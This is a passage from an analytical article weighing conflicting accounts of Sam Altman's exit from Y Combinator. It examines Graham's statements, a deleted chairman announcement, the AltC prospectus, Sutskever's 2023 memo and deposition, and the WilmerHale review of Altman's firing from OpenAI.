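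In his most recent comments on YC, Altman discussed its start-ups but not his departure. Sataua (2026), in *Sam Altman learned at Y Combinator that powerful leaders can govern*, reports him saying that YC, as a small shareholder, could not give founders orders, and that "at best you can govern". Altman has generally limited himself to denials about the end of his presidency and left Graham to describe what happened.

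Altman's denial that he resisted conflicts with the New Yorker's report, but not necessarily with Graham's remark that he "agreed immediately". Altman could have agreed in one conversation and then spent months looking for a role that let him keep some influence at YC. Partners who wanted him gone would probably consider that resistance, though he might not.

| | The Journal, 2023 | Graham, 2023 to 2026 | The New Yorker, 2026 | Altman |
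|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Who acted?** | YC's leaders asked him to resign | Livingston told him to choose | Partners complained to Graham, who spoke to Altman with Livingston | Says only that YC did not fire him |
| **Why?** | He was often absent, and partners lost faith in him | He was going to run OpenAI full-time | Partners were frustrated and mistrusted him | He wanted to focus on OpenAI |
| **Did he resist?** | Proposed becoming chairman | Publicly: no, he agreed at once | Yes, in practice, after agreeing to go | No |
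| **Could he have stayed?** | Not reported | Yes, if he had given up running OpenAI | Not reported, but the parting was "not entirely mutual" | Has not said |

The four accounts have more in common than the argument over "fired" suggests. None describes Altman resigning before anyone at YC had raised the matter, although his own is too brief to rule that out. All four mention OpenAI. They differ on whether Graham and Livingston would have let him stay, and on whether the pair wanted a decision because his time was divided or because their partners no longer believed him.

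### How far to believe Graham

There is a good case for Graham's version. He and Livingston are the best witnesses to their own reasons, and he has given his account on the record three times without changing who spoke to Altman or how Altman answered. YC gave OpenAI as the reason in 2019, when nobody was publicly accusing Altman of anything. A firm whose president is about to run another company full-time needs to ask him which job he wants, even if it likes him. Graham has also volunteered details that don't help Altman, including the moral pressure and the possibility that Altman lied, which someone who only wanted to protect him would have left out.

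The unnamed partners could be sincere and still be wrong about why Altman left. If they had complained about him and then saw him go, they would naturally connect the two, but Livingston might have acted for a different reason, or because of both the complaints and OpenAI. According to the subheading of *Sam Altman's Knack for Dodging Bullets*, the top leaders of three organisations lost confidence in Altman. If Graham is right, YC should not be counted among the three, at least not on account of its founders.

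Graham was less well placed to know what the partners thought. He had handed over management in 2014, and he says that he and Livingston relied on the president to tell them whether the partners were happy. His denial is about the founders' motives and doesn't show that the partners trusted Altman. His story of the unhappy partner suggests that some of them had doubts about Altman, at least as a manager.

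The first of Gruber's two objections to relying on Graham is that Graham has never called Altman honest in any of these replies. Graham's statement that "we didn't want him to leave" doesn't amount to saying that Altman can be trusted, and Gruber finds the omission conspicuous. Graham was correcting a story about his own conduct, so he had no obligation to add a character reference. But he had praised Altman's character freely when he appointed him in 2014, and he could easily have added a sentence in his favour in 2026, when a national magazine was asking whether Altman could be trusted. His silence is slight evidence that he has reservations about Altman, but not that his account of the exit is false.

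The other objection is that journalists should disclose YC's stake in OpenAI when they quote Graham on Altman's character. Gruber argued this a month after his first article, writing that YC owns about 0.6% of OpenAI. At the company's $852 billion valuation, a figure that Newsday (2026) also gives, that stake would be worth about $5.1 billion.

It is well established that a stake exists. Altman confirmed in court in May 2026 that he holds an indirect interest in OpenAI through YC, according to Bloomberg Government's *Altman Testifies About 'Hair-Raising' OpenAI Chat With Musk* (2026), which does not give its size. The 0.6% figure comes from one unnamed person who, Gruber says, knows several OpenAI investors, so it may well be secondhand.

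Gruber's figure also doesn't support his claim that Graham personally has billions of dollars at stake. The holding belongs to YC, and Graham and Livingston are two of its four founding partners. They would need a claim on about a fifth of it to have even $1 billion between them, and nobody has reported their share. Their stake could still be very large, and Gruber is right that readers should know about it. But if YC's partners also share in its investments, as partners in such firms usually do, the unnamed partners who criticised Altman did so against the same financial interest.

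## What documents and sworn testimony add

YC published two posts about Altman's departure in 2019, and people often confuse them. The 8 March post, which announced him as chairman, appeared under YC's own name. Altman signed the 20 May post, which named his successor. The Journal was referring to the March post when it reported that Altman had announced a title the partners never approved.

### The chairman announcement

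According to the original wording that Modgil quoted, YC wrote in March that Altman was "transitioning to Chairman of YC" and had passed his operational duties to other partners. He would still share responsibility for YC's "long-term social and economic success". Some journalists thought he was already chairman. Somerville wrote of Altman "remaining chairman", and VentureBeat also described him as continuing in the role.

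YC later removed the passage. The April 2024 version of the announcement (Y Combinator, 2019) does not mention Altman or a chairman. It covers only the 12,000 applications, a larger Demo Day and a possible move to San Francisco. That month, the journalist Sara Bloomberg published an article under a headline stating that Altman was not on YC's board and asking why he had claimed to chair it.

The deletion fits the Journal's report that the partners had never agreed. It is also fairly good evidence that somebody at YC objected to the original wording. YC might have been updating an outdated sentence, but companies rarely rewrite old announcements because someone has since changed jobs. They publish a new one, as YC did in May.

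It is less clear who was responsible for that wording. According to the Journal, Altman published the announcement himself, but the post carries the firm's name and the deleted passage referred to him in the third person. As president, he could presumably have issued a statement in YC's name. If he did so without the partners' agreement, he publicly presented his own proposal as the firm's decision.

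In the May post, Altman wrote that he would "of course, remain an advisor to YC". "Remain" is an odd word to use ten weeks after YC called him its chairman, and he did not mention the chairmanship.

### The 2021 securities filing

The title reappeared two years later, in March 2021, when Altman and the banker Michael Klein applied to list AltC Acquisition Corp, a shell company that would raise money from the public and then look for a private business to buy. The prospectus text on SPACInsider names Altman as AltC's chief executive and lists chairman of YC's board of directors among his current positions. Renaissance Capital, which analyses new share listings, repeated the title in its summary of the offering.

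A wrong title is more serious in a prospectus than in a blog post, because investors are entitled to rely on a prospectus and American law requires the chief executive to sign the registration statement that contains it. Few of AltC's investors would have cared much whether the head of OpenAI also chaired YC, but the title made it look as though he still had a senior role there.

This may have been an innocent mistake. Lawyers often compile these biographies from older ones, and Altman may have signed without reading his closely. He may also have believed he still held the title, although he had called himself an adviser in May 2019.

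The filing is still better evidence about Altman's honesty at Loopt than anything the newspapers printed, because it contains a specific, dated statement that appears to be false. But nobody has proved that he knew it was false, so he could have been careless.

### The order of events in March 2019

OpenAI announced its for-profit subsidiary on Monday 11 March 2019, three days after YC announced that Altman was stepping down. VentureBeat's article about his move still described OpenAI as a non-profit and Altman as its co-chair.

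In his 2024 statement, Graham reverses the order of these events, saying that OpenAI had already announced the subsidiary when Livingston told Altman to choose. If Graham meant the public announcement, he was wrong, because Altman had given up the presidency by then.

More probably, Graham meant that he and Livingston had heard about the plan privately. OpenAI would have needed more than a weekend to design a new corporate structure, and Livingston had backed the company from the start. If so, the dates support Graham's account, because two announcements so close together look like parts of one arrangement.

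Placing the conversation between 11 March and 20 May, when YC finally named a successor, also does little to support Graham's literal wording. The AltC prospectus gives March 2019 as the end of Altman's presidency, and he had already handed over the daily work by then, so Livingston would have been asking him to give up a job he had left.

The dates make it likely that OpenAI determined when Altman left YC. They are much weaker evidence about whether the founders would have kept him. If partners had been complaining since 2018, as the New Yorker reported, his move to OpenAI would have been a convenient time to resolve the complaints.

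### The Sutskever memo

OpenAI's directors had read a version of the YC story before any newspaper printed it. In a pretrial deposition for Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI on 1 October 2025, Ilya Sutskever described under oath how this happened.

Sutskever said that in 2023 he had discussed Altman with the three independent directors. One or all of them, most likely Adam D'Angelo, then asked him for supporting screenshots. He compiled a 52-page memo, with most or all of the screenshots coming from Mira Murati, the chief technology officer. On the first page he accused Altman of "a consistent pattern of lying" and of undermining his executives and pitting them against one another. Sutskever thought the directors should fire Altman.

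He sent the memo as a disappearing email because he was afraid it would leak. He did not send it to Altman because he felt that if Altman learned of the discussions, he "would just find a way to make them disappear".

On the second page, Sutskever wrote that Altman "was pushed out from YC for similar behaviors". He listed creating chaos, starting lots of new projects and pitting people against each other, and concluded that Altman had not been managing YC well. Very few people knew anything like this in 2023. According to the Journal, even Peter Thiel, Altman's mentor and the first backer of his fund Hydrazine, went years without knowing the circumstances of Altman's exit.

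The new projects match the Journal's later report that partners thought Altman was straying from YC's core business. But the passage leaves out his absences, which were central to both newspapers' accounts, and lying, which was the memo's main charge against him at OpenAI. It does include "pitting people against each other", which is what Sutskever believed Altman was doing at OpenAI. People who pass on a story tend to stress whatever resembles their own experience, so the YC story may have changed a little before it was written down.

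### From Lightcap to the directors

Sarah Eddy, a lawyer for OpenAI, asked Sutskever where he had got the YC story. He said Murati had told him, relating a conversation with Brad Lightcap, OpenAI's chief operating officer. Sutskever had not spoken to Lightcap or tried to check the story with him. The directors were therefore reading an account that had passed from Lightcap to Murati to Sutskever.

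Lightcap worked at YC before he joined OpenAI in 2018, so he could have heard complaints about Altman from colleagues there. But he had left YC by March 2019, so he would probably have needed someone else to tell him what Livingston and Graham said to Altman. He also does not seem to have been campaigning against Altman, since he wrote the memo to staff the day after the firing in which he ruled out malfeasance.

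The same part of the memo claimed, again based on what Murati had told Sutskever, that OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, had been "essentially fired" from the payments company Stripe. Eddy asked Sutskever why he had not checked this with Brockman, who worked with him at OpenAI. "It didn't occur to me," Sutskever said. He said he had "fully believed" what Murati was telling him.

A more important accusation had the same weakness. Sutskever wrote that Altman had lied to Murati about whether another executive, Jason Kwon, thought a new model, GPT-4 Turbo, needed the Deployment Safety Board's review before release. Sutskever had never asked Kwon. Under questioning, he did not know whether the model had gone through the review or whether Altman had wanted it to. "In hindsight, I realize that I didn't know it," he said, adding that at the time he thought he did.

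He told Eddy that he had since learned "the critical importance of firsthand knowledge for matters like this". He still thought secondhand knowledge could be very useful, but called it "an invitation for further investigation". He was criticizing his method, but when Eddy asked whether he had learned facts that changed his view, he said no.

Eddy was defending OpenAI and had a strong reason to bring out the memo's faults. Sutskever assumed that OpenAI was paying his lawyers, which may have made him more tactful. His admissions are still believable because they make him look careless and gained him little.

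They weaken the YC passage much more than the memo as a whole. Murati had worked with Altman at OpenAI and could supply screenshots of what people there had written, but neither she nor Sutskever had witnessed his exit from YC.

### Lost trust and safety

Fan and Nguyen, writing in the Harvard Journal of Law & Technology, quote the board's claim in November 2023 that it had fired Altman after "a deliberative review process". But Sutskever testified that the process was "rushed" and blamed the directors' inexperience in board matters.

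WilmerHale, the law firm that investigated Altman's firing for OpenAI, had reached a similar view by March 2024. Its lawyers reviewed more than 30,000 documents and held dozens of interviews. According to the summary OpenAI published, they found that the directors had fired Altman on a shortened timetable, without a full inquiry and without giving him a chance to respond.

WilmerHale also concluded that the directors fired Altman because their relationship with him had broken down and they no longer trusted him, not because of worries about product safety, the pace of development or OpenAI's finances. It found that they acted within their "broad discretion" in removing him, but that his conduct "did not mandate removal". The summary does not exonerate Altman, although his supporters have treated it that way, because a board may lose trust in someone for good or bad reasons and the summary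 does not establish whether he lied. WilmerHale was examining the events of November 2023, so its findings do not help with questions about Loopt or YC.

Safety and trust are also harder to separate than the summary suggests. Sutskever accused Altman of dishonesty about a safety review for GPT-4 Turbo, and Toner has said that he misinformed the directors about safety procedures. Directors can consider a model harmless and still decide that they cannot oversee a chief executive who misleads them about how the company checks it. WilmerHale's conclusion is good evidence that a frightening breakthrough did not cause the firing, but some of the alleged lies could still have been about safety.

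Sutskever's testimony complicates Toner's account of how Altman tried to get her off the board. Sutskever remembered her research paper as praising OpenAI's competitor Anthropic, and thought publishing it was "not far from obviously inappropriate" for an OpenAI director. He discussed her removal with Altman and at one point supported it. Altman may still have lied about what other directors thought, but Sutskever, who was also on the board, had objections of his own.

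Sutskever also recalled a meeting after the firing at which executives warned that OpenAI would be destroyed unless Altman came back, and that its destruction would contradict its mission. Toner replied, in substance, that letting the company be destroyed would be consistent with the mission. Sutskever disagreed. Toner's answer helps explain why she held out against the staff, but she gave it after the board had voted to remove Altman, so it isn't evidence of why the board did so.

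### The 2026 trial

Musk accused OpenAI and Altman of breaking the company's founding agreement by putting profit ahead of the public good. How Altman left YC was not part of that claim and mattered only to his credibility as a witness. Altman admitted under cross-examination that he had heard people call him a liar, but this confirms only that the complaints exist, which nobody seriously disputes.

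Altman's sworn denial that YC fired him deserves more weight than a remark to a reporter, because lying under oath is a crime. But the denial depends on what "fired" means, and Graham rejects that word too. Altman could honestly deny being fired even if he would have lost the presidency by refusing to go. A lawyer could reduce this ambiguity by asking who first brought up his leaving, in which month, and whether the partners had approved the title of chairman before the post went up.

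### Whether the YC story influenced the board

Whether Altman's earlier troubles happened as reported is a separate question from whether they affected OpenAI's directors. Stories about Loopt or YC could have helped turn the directors against him only if they had heard them, whether or not the stories were true.

The memo is weak evidence on the first question. It shows that, weeks before the Post report, people inside OpenAI were saying YC had pushed Altman out, so the newspapers did not invent the story. But it is not another firsthand account of what happened at YC, and some of the newspapers' unnamed sources may have heard the story from the same people.

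The memo shows that the directors had the YC story in writing when they voted, but they also had other reasons for concern. Sutskever testified that the directors were already worried, and already knew what he thought of Altman, before he sent them anything. The Journal reported that he gave them about 20 examples of Altman misleading OpenAI executives. Given those examples, a few unverified sentences about YC are very unlikely to have decided the vote.

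They could still have made the directors less willing to give Altman another chance. A board may warn a chief executive and wait if it thinks his behaviour is new, but a warning looks much less promising if the board believes he has already lost a job over it.

In her podcast interview, Toner credited the YC story to the press, although Sutskever had sent her the memo before the firing. This suggests that the passage did not make much of an impression on her. She may have forgotten it, or preferred to cite newspapers rather than a confidential document.

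She also credited the Loopt story to the press. In the part of the memo about Altman's past that Eddy read out, Sutskever mentioned YC but not Loopt. Nothing in his testimony or Toner's interview suggests that the directors knew about the complaints at Loopt when they fired Altman.
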